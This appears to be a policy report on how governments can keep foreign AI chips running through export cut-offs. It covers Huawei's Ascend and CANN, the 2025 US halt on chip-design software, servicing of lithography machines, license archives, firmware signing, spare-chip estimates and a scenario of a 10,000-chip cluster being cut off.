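CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. In September 2025, Huawei set up a technical steering committee for CANN and promised to open its source code (Huawei, *Ascend*, 2025). By February 2026, the company was calling CANN "fully open-sourced" and said developers could now freely use its libraries of ready-made routines, the software that plans the order of calculations, and its programming languages (Huawei, 2026).

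The list doesn't mention the driver or the firmware. Huawei went on to release the foundation of its compiler, the program that translates developers' code into instructions for the chip, in August 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* (2026). Ascend owners are now in roughly the same position as AMD owners, because outsiders can repair most of the programming platform but not the firmware.

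Open code doesn't make the platform easy to use. Chinese developers complained in 2024 that CANN was slow, unstable and poorly documented, and Huawei sent its own engineers to large customers to help them move their programs. Xu acknowledged developers' difficulties in a speech a year later, according to The Digital Insider's *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025).

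The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, to train its next model on Ascend chips. The company ran into persistent technical problems and couldn't complete a successful training run, even with a team of Huawei engineers at its offices. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, which means running a finished model. The report relied on unnamed sources, but the result is technically plausible. Training keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, so one unreliable connection can interrupt all of them, while inference can run on small groups of chips, where a failure in one group doesn't stop the others.

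Ascend has improved since then. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on Ascend. Huawei now claims its newest cloud service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes. But Nvidia still dominated the training of China's most advanced models in July 2026, according to Li's article on China's market shares.

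AI coding tools may reduce the work of moving to Ascend, but they have had less CANN code than CUDA code to learn from, and few people have measured how well they write CANN code. *LiveCANNBench* (2026) is an early attempt, with over 400 programming tasks taken from real CANN projects. TechRadar's *Brave or foolhardy?* points out that Nvidia has refined CUDA for nearly 20 years. A firm that moves to Ascend loses much of the advice, testing and reusable code that CUDA's users have built up.

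### The design-software stop of 2025

A chip with billions of transistors is too complex to lay out by hand, so engineers describe what the circuit should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software works out where each part goes, simulates the result and checks it against the factory's rules. Three companies dominate the EDA market: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, a US-based part of the German company Siemens. Together they had more than 70% of the Chinese market in 2025, according to Xinhua, as cited in a Reuters report in Taipei Times (2025).

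The US Commerce Department stopped them from supplying China that May. It used "is informed" letters, which impose a license requirement on the recipient without a change to the published rules. Such letters usually name particular customers, but these covered everyone in China and Chinese military users anywhere, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis' analysis, *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025).

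| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 23 | The Commerce Department sends letters to Cadence and Siemens |
| May 29 | Synopsys receives its letter, while Chinese customers find they can't download software from Cadence or a major Siemens tool |
| May 30 | Synopsys tells its staff in China to stop sales and new orders |
| Mid-June | Synopsys resumes some sales and partly reopens its support website |
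| July 2 | The Commerce Department withdraws the restrictions |
| July 3 | Siemens announces that it has restored full access |

Chinese customers first lost access to software downloads. Caixin Global's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) quotes a source at a Chinese design company who could still reach Synopsys's software on May 29, but not Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre, which checks finished layouts. Synopsys told staff in a letter the next day that it had also closed its support website to Chinese customers. The ban included employees of foreign companies who worked at sites in China.

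Software that customers had already installed kept working. Kirkland & Ellis concluded that the letters didn't affect that software but did prohibit "updates, patches and other services." That ban goes further than the general export rules, which normally allow bug fixes. The Commerce Department had used the same kind of letter in April to stop Nvidia's H20 sales, and could presumably use one to stop Nvidia's patches too.

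How long the installed tools could have kept working depends on their licenses. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025), citing the Chinese technology site Mydrivers, describes Synopsys contracts of two to three and a half years, with a new license key each year. Mydrivers concluded that customers could keep using the tools at least until their contracts ended, but this assumes Synopsys could still issue the yearly keys, which is not obvious.

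If a Chinese design company had signed a three-year contract in August 2024, its first key would have expired in August 2025. The company could have kept working until August 2027 if the letters allowed new keys. Otherwise, its engineers would have lost their tools within three months of the order, with two paid years left. The company could therefore have been cut off in the same way as Russia's cloud gaming companies were when Nvidia refused to renew their vGPU licenses.

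The order applied to Synopsys for 34 days, which was too short to settle the question. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, only about 9% of yearly license keys came up for renewal in that time. None of the 2025 accounts describes a customer whose tools stopped working.

Access began to return before the order ended. Several Chinese chip companies logged in to Synopsys's support website after Presidents Trump and Xi spoke by phone on June 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Vital chipmaking software access restored to China*. By mid-June, Synopsys was again selling some hardware and ready-made circuit designs, but not its main design tools. Synopsys (2025) announced on July 2 that the restrictions were gone, and Siemens followed with *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025).

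The United States probably wanted the order more as leverage than as a lasting ban. China was restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, and the two governments were negotiating over them. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, thought the order looked like "a negotiating tactic" because a permanent one would have done disproportionate damage. This is little reassurance to customers, since a Chinese chip designer could have followed every rule and still lost support over the rare earths dispute.

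The short ban had lasting effects on both sides. Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, said it made customers hesitate over long-term investments, according to DIGITIMES. The Wire China reports that it helped Chinese developers of design software, but according to reports at the time, their tools were usable only for chips made with 7-nanometer or older, less advanced manufacturing processes.

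Huawei was less exposed to the 2025 order than other Chinese companies, because it had been on the Entity List since 2019 and had already lost normal access to American design tools. In 2023 it announced that it had worked with Chinese partners to develop replacement tools for designing chips at 14 nanometers and older. Huawei hasn't said which tools it uses for its more advanced Ascend chips. The order mattered most to the many other Chinese chip designers, including Huawei's domestic rivals in AI.

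### Factory machines that need constant service

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML makes the best ones, but has never shipped China its most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Chinese factories use ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose each layer several times to get finer patterns. This costs more and ruins more chips, but IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) explains that Huawei's Ascend chips are made this way. More than 300 DUV machines that China bought between 2024 and early 2026 are now thought to be running there.

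An AI chip can run for years without a visit from its vendor, but a lithography machine can't. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keeping full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines, prevent breakdowns and replace parts. The laser that produces the light in a DUV machine also wears out. **Withholding service could therefore stop a chip factory much faster than withholding patches could stop an AI data center.**

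The United States already forbids American toolmakers, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories. ASML and Tokyo Electron may still do so. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, is meant to close this gap. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to adopt restrictions like America's. If they refused, the United States would apply its own rules to their machines, which all contain some American technology. IO+ expects the act to end maintenance, software updates and spare parts for ASML's existing machines in China.

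ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect all the affected machines to be unusable within a year, but it doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who service the machines are Chinese and could do the same work for a Chinese employer at a higher salary. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply the lasers. Other parts would be harder to replace, and the bill is unclear on whether independent suppliers could still deliver them.

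The American withdrawal is the best available evidence, and it partly supports the skeptics, because Chinese factories have kept making advanced chips without American technicians. But Chinese companies make good substitutes for many American machines, especially those that deposit and etch thin layers of material, and they make nothing comparable to ASML's. If parts ran short, a factory could take them from some machines to keep others running, so Ascend output would probably fall over several years rather than stop all at once.

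ASML may also have a faster way to disable its newest machines. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the company had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable the EUV machines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips, if China invaded Taiwan. No similar report exists for the DUV machines in China. A Chinese factory manager would still have good reason to keep ASML's machines off the internet and to test every update before installing it.

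The Dutch government calls the MATCH Act's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the act would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines sooner. ASML has a large financial interest in opposing the act. Service in China brings in between $1 billion and $1.5 billion, and IO+ puts the total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion. But the ban on design software did lead Chinese companies to develop their own sooner.

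Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that a later version of the bill dropped some restrictions but kept a countrywide limit on ASML's best DUV machines. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wanted further changes and thought the bill could slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The negotiated defense bill still included the chipmaking bill, along with the Chip Security Act, though negotiators may have changed its servicing terms.

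### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make almost all of it. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024.

TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in Ascend 910Cs in 2025, along with processor silicon from TSMC. Huawei had probably stockpiled these parts. In September 2025 it announced its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the Ascend 950 but didn't name the manufacturer. If Chinese factories can't make enough HBM, the shortage could limit Ascend output even if every lithography machine keeps running.

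### Should another country buy Ascend?

Huawei began renting out Ascend 950 clusters to customers outside China on November 30, 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). This gives governments that worry about Washington an alternative to Nvidia, but they would depend on another vendor and the foreign government behind it. Huawei could also end a rental at any time, so owning the chips would be safer.

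| What the owner needs | Nvidia chips in China | Ascend chips in China | Ascend chips in a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware and patches | Nvidia, under US law | Huawei, under Chinese law | Huawei, under Chinese law |
| Programming platform | CUDA, closed | CANN, mostly open | CANN, mostly open |
| More chips | Nvidia, with US approval | Whatever Huawei can produce | Whatever Huawei can spare, perhaps with Chinese approval |
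| Legal risk from use | Low if the purchase was lawful | US penalties, hard to enforce in China | US penalties, easier to enforce |

The legal risk comes from the US guidance of May 2025 on General Prohibition Ten. The guidance named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips that were probably made without a required US license. The same reasoning would apply to the Ascend 950 if its makers used American equipment without a license. The Commerce Department first announced that using the chips "anywhere in the world" broke the rules, then removed those words. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law.

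Washington can't easily fine another country's ministry, but the bank that finances the ministry's data center and the company that runs it may need dollars, American software or Nvidia chips for other projects. This pressure can be strong. Within days of the guidance, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips there.

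On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

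The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. A foreign Ascend owner could therefore probably keep using and repairing the open parts of CANN whatever Beijing decided. The exemption wouldn't cover closed firmware or the unpublished methods for connecting thousands of chips, and it is too early to know whether China would ever refuse a license for these. A buyer who switched to Ascend would be leaving a vendor whose government has often restricted AI chips for one whose government is only now writing its rules.

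Buying Ascend chips looks like a poor choice for most countries in 2026. They would get weaker chips in uncertain quantities, have to rewrite their software and risk American penalties. It makes more sense for a country that can't buy Nvidia chips anyway, such as Russia or Iran, or one that wants a small Ascend cluster as a fallback and whose lawyers think the risk is acceptable.

### Japan's smaller attempt

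Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, designs its own AI chips, the MN-Core series, and writes the software for them. A Japanese ministry that used them would get its drivers, firmware and patches from a domestic vendor, as a Chinese ministry does with Huawei's chips. Japan isn't under American chip restrictions, so Preferred Networks can use foreign factories and the latest design tools. It had TSMC make its earlier chips, and in 2024 it ordered a more advanced one from Samsung.

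This makes better chips possible than China can make alone, but every new batch depends on Taiwan or South Korea. Japan hopes to change that with Rapidus, a state-backed manufacturer that plans to begin mass production in 2027. Rapidus plans to use a process developed with IBM and EUV machines from ASML. Preferred Networks agreed in January 2025 to work with Rapidus on future chips.

The Japanese project is tiny compared with Huawei's, and few outside developers write programs for MN-Core. But Japan has some bargaining power that most buyers lack, because chip factories everywhere need Tokyo Electron's machines and Japanese materials. If the United States tried to withhold design software from Japan, the Japanese government could threaten to withhold supplies that American chip companies need.

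## What a government can secure when it buys foreign chips

A government that prepares for a cut-off can keep foreign AI chips running for most of their useful life, at a cost of roughly a tenth of the purchase price. It does this mainly by keeping licenses, software and spare parts on its own premises. It can do much less about flaws in signed firmware, and very little if the vendor refuses to sell it the next generation of chips.

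### Contract terms and the vendor's home law

Nvidia promises little in its standard terms. Under the license for its license-server software, Nvidia may change the software without notice and is "not obligated to support or update" it. A government can ask for more. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) puts Nvidia's "sovereign AI" revenue at roughly $30 billion, or 14% of its total. At $60,000 per chip, about what Mistral's banks lent per chip, a 10,000-chip cluster costs $600 million, or 2% of that sovereign AI revenue. One such buyer has some bargaining power, and several buying together would have more.

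License terms are the first priority because an expired license can stop shared chips within days. The unofficial *NVIDIA Enterprise Licensing Guide* describes perpetual licenses, which allow indefinite use and include five years of support. But a perpetual license is of little use once its license file expires. Nvidia limits these files to three years, so the contract should also require files without that limit. If Nvidia refuses, the buyer can use node-locked licenses, which last as long as the entitlement, for the virtual machines it needs most.

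The customer should have at least two license servers on its premises. Nvidia lets an operator link as many as nine, so that another takes over when one fails. Having a spare matters more after a cut-off, when the operator may need Nvidia's portal to repair a broken server and can't reach it.

A notice period of, say, six months protects a customer if Nvidia decides for its own reasons to retire a product. It would not have helped against the US orders on chip-design software in 2025 and on Fable 5 in 2026, which took effect almost at once. A contract that requires Nvidia to send each new driver, firmware file and license file within a week of release is safer, because the customer will always have nearly current software when an order arrives.

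The contract should also require security-only updates for at least five years. These are easier to send under US export rules than drivers that add functions, and Nvidia already makes them for its older generations. Making them for a current generation would take Nvidia some engineering time.

A contract yields to the vendor's home law, so no German court can make Nvidia break American export rules. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to go to court against any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read this as an implicit admission that the companies' European clouds are still exposed to US law. A lawsuit may also be too slow. The US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, sooner than most courts would have ruled.

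A contract is still useful in two ways. It binds the vendor when the decision is commercial, or when the law allows a patch but the vendor's lawyers would rather not send it. It can also require the vendor to deliver files and parts before any government order restricts them.

### Local copies of everything

The cheapest protection is a complete archive of the software the site needs. It should hold the drivers with their matching firmware, CUDA libraries, containers, Linux packages, AI models and manuals. It also needs the firmware for servers, network cards and switches, which operators easily forget. Keeping the archive requires some storage and a few people's time.

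The chip will reject altered firmware, but it doesn't check CUDA libraries or containers. When those files arrive, staff should verify the vendor's signatures on them, or compare their hashes with values obtained through a separate channel, and then store the files where nobody can overwrite them. Staff should also keep older releases so they can undo a bad update if the chip's fuses allow it.

An untested archive is unreliable. A good test is to disconnect an empty server from the internet, rebuild it from the archive and run a model. The first attempt will probably fail because some installation script needs to download a file. Repeating the test every few months finds such gaps while the operator can still fill them.

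Archiving old software doesn't fix its known flaws, so an archive helps a closed research team much more than a public cloud, which may have to give up much of its business to stay safe.

### Disconnected sites

American cloud companies sell several kinds of "sovereign" service, which Meinhardt and colleagues sort by who runs them and how connected they are. In some, the American company runs everything and the customer holds the encryption keys. In others, a local firm operates the American technology, as the French companies S3NS and Bleu do with Google's and Microsoft's. Both arrangements protect data from foreign requests to some degree, but neither by itself guarantees that the service would survive the loss of the American supplier. Disconnected clouds are meant to survive that loss. Amazon has built this kind of infrastructure for British intelligence agencies, and the Malaysian company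 DNeX operates a disconnected cloud.

An air gap protects a site against remote commands and location checks, and makes unpatched drivers less dangerous. But the site needs cleared staff to carry in every update by hand, and it can't easily sell capacity to the public. It still needs spare parts and will eventually need new chips.

Some "air-gapped" sites are less independent than the label suggests. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated these systems really are, and note that many European defense agencies may still be exposed to a kill switch because they rely so heavily on American cloud companies. Before accepting a site, a buyer can test its independence by running it for 90 days without letting in any files or engineers from the vendor, and by setting the clocks forward on a test server to find certificates and licenses that will expire.

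### Escrow fails without signing rights

In source-code escrow, a neutral agent holds the vendor's code and releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the vendor going bankrupt or ending support. This could help a lot with CUDA libraries, because a ministry with the source code and engineers who understood it could fix a flaw and install the fix the same day.

A firmware deposit is useless without a way to sign what the ministry builds from it. Nvidia won't deposit its signing key, and shouldn't, because a thief could use it against every customer.

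A narrower option is for the vendor to burn the hash of a second public key into one customer's chips at the factory and have the startup code accept either that key or the vendor's. The customer could then sign firmware for its own 10,000 chips but nobody else's. Another is for the vendor to sign a file in advance that turns off the signature check on chips with listed serial numbers, and put that file in escrow. Both are technically feasible for a new chip, but only if the vendor designs them in before production.

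The escrow agreement also has to still work if the US government forbids helping the customer. An American agent probably can't release the deposit in that case, so the code has to be abroad beforehand, and sending firmware source code abroad may itself need a US license. The customer should also ask the agent to build the firmware from the deposited code and compare it with the file the vendor ships. If the two don't match, something is missing from the deposit.

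### Independent review

A customer who can't change a chip's firmware can at least ask someone to check it for hidden functions. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center designs, runs a program for this called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). The group's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* page covers GPUs, processors, network controllers and storage. When the program began in October 2023, the chip companies AMD, SK Hynix and Intel were taking part, according to ThePrint.

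NCC Group, one of the approved reviewers, explains that each review starts with a threat model, which sets out what an attacker might try. The reviewer then examines the firmware, and does a smaller review of the changes in later versions. An early example is NCC Group (2023), a review of the open security design Caliptra.

Buyers can easily overestimate what a review means, because it has no pass or fail result. The detailed report is confidential, and IOActive, another reviewer, publishes only a signed short form. A government should therefore make the full report a condition of purchase and check that the hash of the reviewed firmware matches the file on its own servers. In January 2026 the project added S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for each type of device. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes it as the missing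 guidance on what vendors should build.

Britain has tried a much more demanding review. In 2010 Huawei opened a center in Banbury where British staff with security clearance examined the source code of its telecom equipment. After years of work, the center's oversight board could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff couldn't confirm that the code they read was running in British networks. A government that wants to review AI chip firmware should insist on being able to build the shipped file from the source code, or it may have the same problem.

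Even a perfect review covers only one version. A vendor under orders could add a disabling function in the next update, and the customer would have to wait for another review or install the update on trust.

### A second signature for the owner

Caliptra lets the owner block such an update. It is an open design for a chip's root of trust, the small part that starts first and checks what runs after it. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022, according to Bryankel (2025), in *Caliptra 2.1*. The specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), the group that hosts the project, describes how Caliptra checks its own firmware:

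1. It compares the vendor's public keys with a hash stored in the chip's fuses.
2. It compares the owner's public key with a second stored hash.
3. It checks the vendor's signature and the owner's signature.
4. It compares the firmware's security version with a number in the fuses and refuses anything older.

The firmware runs only if both the vendor's and the owner's signatures are valid. An owner who distrusts an update can therefore block it by refusing to sign. But the owner can't run their own patch without the vendor's signature, so having a key doesn't help a customer who can't get updates from the vendor.

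An owner that loses its key may be unable to approve any new firmware. The protection works only if someone has stored the owner's hash, so a buyer should check that the server maker has set it.

OpenTitan, an open design for a separate security chip, gives the owner more control. Its draft protocol lets owners install their own firmware keys and later transfer the chip to a new owner "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer." A ministry could therefore sign its own firmware. But the manufacturer still signs the first updatable boot stage, according to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, and the owner signs the next. If a chip ends up without a valid owner, only the manufacturer can recover it.

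If the GSP worked like OpenTitan and the customer had its source code, a customer cut off by the vendor could repair almost everything. So far, neither design gives anyone this power over a leading AI chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* lists AMD, ASPEED and Axiado as the first companies to build Caliptra into products, and AMD's plans cover server chips. Nvidia helped found the project, but its data center GPUs start with Nvidia's own security processor.

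American policy also makes owner signing less likely. A customer who can replace the firmware can remove a location check, so the US government is unlikely to encourage owner signing while Congress is trying to require such checks. A second signature fits that policy better, because it lets the owner refuse new firmware but not change what is already installed.

### A second vendor and portable software

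Buying from a second vendor protects a customer if the first one raises prices, drops a product or sends its chips elsewhere. The amount of work involved depends on the customer's software. PyTorch, the framework in which most developers now write AI models, runs on both Nvidia and AMD chips, so a program that uses only PyTorch may need few changes, while hand-written CUDA code needs much more work.

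The best evidence comes from LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that European public bodies bought with nearly 12,000 AMD chips. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on LUMI and again on Nvidia A100s to check that its code worked on both. The two models performed almost identically. DeepSeek, however, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed. AMD's software is closer to CUDA and more mature than Huawei's was in 2025, and the institute designed its code for both vendors from the start. A ministry with ten years of CUDA programs should expect a result somewhere between the institute's and DeepSeek's. Meinhardt and colleagues list "extensive code rewrites" among the costs of leaving Nvidia.

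A government could split its purchase unevenly, buying a few hundred AMD chips alongside 10,000 from Nvidia, and require its main programs to run on both. The small cluster would cost a few percent of the total, and monthly test runs on it would show whether the programs are still portable. Tanner and colleagues recommend diversifying suppliers and making portability a procurement requirement because they consider full independence infeasible for almost every country.

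Buying AMD chips protects a government well against Nvidia's decisions but does little to protect it against Washington's, because AMD must obey the same US orders. After such an order, the owner could still maintain AMD's mostly open platform. The work of making programs portable would remain useful too, because a program that already runs on two vendors' chips is usually easier to move to a third, including a Chinese or Japanese one.

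### How many spare chips

Operators of large clusters publish how often faults interrupt training, which gives a rough idea of how many chips fail. While training its Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta counted 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory in 54 days on 16,384 chips. If every fault destroyed a chip, a 10,000-chip cluster would lose about 900 chips a year at that rate, or 9%.

Newer data suggests a lower rate. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, the yearly number of interruptions per GPU is

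2.3 × 365 / 8,000 = 0.105

The chips' main memory caused 22.9% of the interruptions, and faulty GPU computation caused 7.4%. Together, these problems affect about 3.2% of chips a year. Faulty computation used to be the top cause of interruptions, but Meta's engineers reduced it by fixing specific faults and quickly removing malfunctioning chips.

| Estimate for 10,000 chips | Chips per year |
|---|---|
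| Meta's Llama 3 record, 2024 | 900 |
| Meta's newer job, GPU and main memory faults | 320 |
| The same, with all PCIe device faults added | 510 |
| Meta's newer job, if a restart fixed 22.7% of these faults | 250 |

PCIe connects the chips to the rest of the server. Some of Meta's PCIe faults involved storage drives rather than GPUs, so 510 is too high for GPUs alone. The last row uses a figure from *Leto* (2026), which distinguishes faults that need a repair from those that only need a restart. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of all failures. In another study, of 256 GPUs, it resolved 73%. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) found that faults requiring a GPU reset were rare over 18 weeks in a cluster that runs finished models.

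Other evidence suggests a need for more spares. Meta removes suspect chips early to keep them from causing interruptions, but each one still has to be replaced or repaired. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as having hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor, though this presumably covers whole servers. Chips may also wear out. According to *GATE* (2025), the GPUs in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and their replacements lasted longer. Warranty Week (2026) found that Nvidia's warranty claims rose from 0.17% of product sales to 0.90% during 2025. Those percentages compare amounts of money, not numbers of chips, so they can't be converted into a failure rate, but the rise is a reason for caution.

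A buyer who wants to keep running for three years without new parts could reasonably plan for 1,000 spare chips per 10,000. At $60,000 each, the spares would cost $60 million, and probably less, because that price is based on Mistral's loan, which also covered installation. Some should come as complete servers, since power supplies, cables and network cards fail too. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) attributes 41% of the maintenance tickets in a ByteDance cluster to hardware faults and 46% to software faults, so the operator also needs people who can diagnose software without calling Nvidia.

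If the site has enough power, it can run the spares too, starting with all 11,000 chips and letting the cluster shrink as they fail. This gets more work out of hardware that loses value every year, though stored chips would wear less.

### Promises and threats between governments

A promise from the vendor's government addresses the problem that a contract can't. Britain obtained one for the F-35, an American fighter that depends heavily on software. In 2006 President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that Britain could operate, upgrade and maintain its F-35s as it saw fit. Three years later, a Pentagon official said that no partner, including Britain, would receive the source code, and that upgrades would come through an American facility. The promise was politically valuable, but Britain still depended on American software.

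An agreement could commit the United States to allow patches and replacement parts for AI chips already delivered, even if it later restricted new sales. Washington would give up little leverage, because it would still control future sales. A later administration could still break the agreement, but other allies would see it do so.

A country could instead threaten to withhold something America needs. The Netherlands looks best placed to try, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about their negotiations over sales to China from 2022 to 2024. The US delayed its toughest measure, which applied American rules to foreign-made machines, mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. None of the former American officials gave fear of Dutch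 retaliation as a reason for the delay.

ASML's position is weaker than its monopoly suggests, because its American subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its best machines. Dylan concludes that a country can gain leverage over a stronger power by withholding a product only if the stronger power can't easily replace the product, would lose more than the country withholding it, and can't force that country to give in by escalating elsewhere, such as in finance or defense. The Netherlands met only the first condition. Japan's chip materials and machines may meet it too, but Japan would probably struggle with the third because it relies on American military protection.

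The evidence comes from a small set of interviews with officials from one friendly administration. The Dutch did gain some time, since ASML reportedly shipped 37 DUV machines to China in October and November 2023, after the deal to restrict them. Delay can also help a country with a cluster to protect, because a few extra months of patches and deliveries would let it fill its patch archive and stock of spare parts.

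### A 10,000-chip cluster is cut off

Suppose that in January 2026 a government opened a cluster of 1,250 servers, each with eight Nvidia Blackwell chips. Of the 10,000 chips, 8,000 run on bare metal and 2,000 serve universities and agencies through vGPUs. On January 4, 2027, a US order ends all licenses, downloads, support, parts and new sales.

The unprepared operator uses Nvidia's cloud for licenses and attestation, downloads containers when it needs them and has no spare chips. The prepared operator has its own license servers with a license file from December 2026, a tested archive, 1,000 spare chips and a way to release encryption keys without Nvidia's attestation service. The failure figures range from those based on Meta's newer failure rate to those based on its older one.

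| Time after the cut-off | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Bare-metal jobs continue. Some containers and protected workloads won't start. The shared chips lose their licenses within about a day and become unusable for AI a day or so later. | Nothing fails. |
| 3 months | The shared chips are back, but each serves one user at a time. 80 to 225 chips have failed. | All users have service. Spares have replaced the failed chips. |
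| 1 year | 320 to 900 chips have failed. Renting to strangers has become dangerous. | Full capacity. The firmware has the same unpatched flaws. |
| 3 years | 930 to 2,460 chips have failed. New AI programs often don't run. | Full capacity at the newer failure rate, about 8,400 chips at the older one. New programs often don't run. The license file has expired. |

On the first day, the difference is almost entirely in licenses and online services. The unprepared operator can get the shared chips working again, but only with one user per chip, so if four users shared each chip before, three now have to wait.

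By the end of the first year, the way failures spread across servers matters more than their number. If each chip has a probability *p* of failing, the share of eight-chip servers with at least one dead chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)^8

If 3.2% of chips fail at random, 23% of eight-chip servers will contain at least one broken chip. If 9% fail, 53% will. Large training jobs usually need complete servers, so an operator who left out every server with a broken chip would lose that share of the cluster. If its technicians could move working chips between servers, they could concentrate the broken ones in a few servers and lose only 3–9% of the cluster. A buyer should therefore get the tools, manuals and training to do this along with the servers, even if it never expects to need them.

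The prepared operator faces an unexpected problem in December 2029, a few weeks before the third anniversary of the cut-off, when its license file from December 2026 expires. If the government bought a five-year entitlement in January 2026 and put node-locked licenses on its most important virtual machines, those licenses would last until January 2031.

After three years, the prepared cluster still does its original work, and the unprepared one does most of its work if its staff are skilled. Neither operator can buy the new chips that its neighbors have. Preparation gives a government about three years to find another supplier or settle the dispute.

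### What to do first

The right order depends on how much the buyer can demand from the vendor and how much damage an interruption would do.

| Priority | Small state | Large ally | Military user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On-site licenses and a tested archive | Contract with scheduled deliveries and security-only patches | Air-gapped operation with a tested archive |
| 2 | Spares for at least a year | Portable software and a small second-vendor cluster | Spares for three years or more |
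| 3 | Portable software | Spares and on-site licenses | Full firmware review and an owner's signature |
| 4 | Joint purchasing with other states | Agreement with Washington on patches and parts | Government guarantee for support |

A small state has little leverage over Nvidia or Washington, so it should start with what it can do alone. The archive and the license servers cost almost nothing compared with the chips, and they prevent the failures that would occur in the first week. It should buy spares next, because they are the only item on its list that it may be unable to buy later. It should leave escrow and custom signing keys to bigger buyers unless it can negotiate as part of a group.

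A large ally such as Germany or Japan can get terms that a small state would not, and should ask for them before it signs. It needs on-site licenses and an archive just as much as a small state does, but a competent operator will set those up routinely. Only the government can negotiate patches that US law will still allow. It is also big enough to make portable software normal among its companies and universities. Over ten years, that may protect it more than any contract clause, because it makes a new supplier easier to adopt when one appears. Together with other allies, it could also press Nvidia to build an owner's signature into a future generation of chips.

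A military user can't accept even a short interruption and can tolerate old software on a closed network, so its first priority should be to disconnect its chips from outside networks. It should also stock more spare parts than a civilian site would. It has the best reason to pay for a full firmware review and to insist on approving every update itself. A guarantee from Washington should be its last priority, because the two governments may disagree in the same crisis in which the military needs the guarantee.
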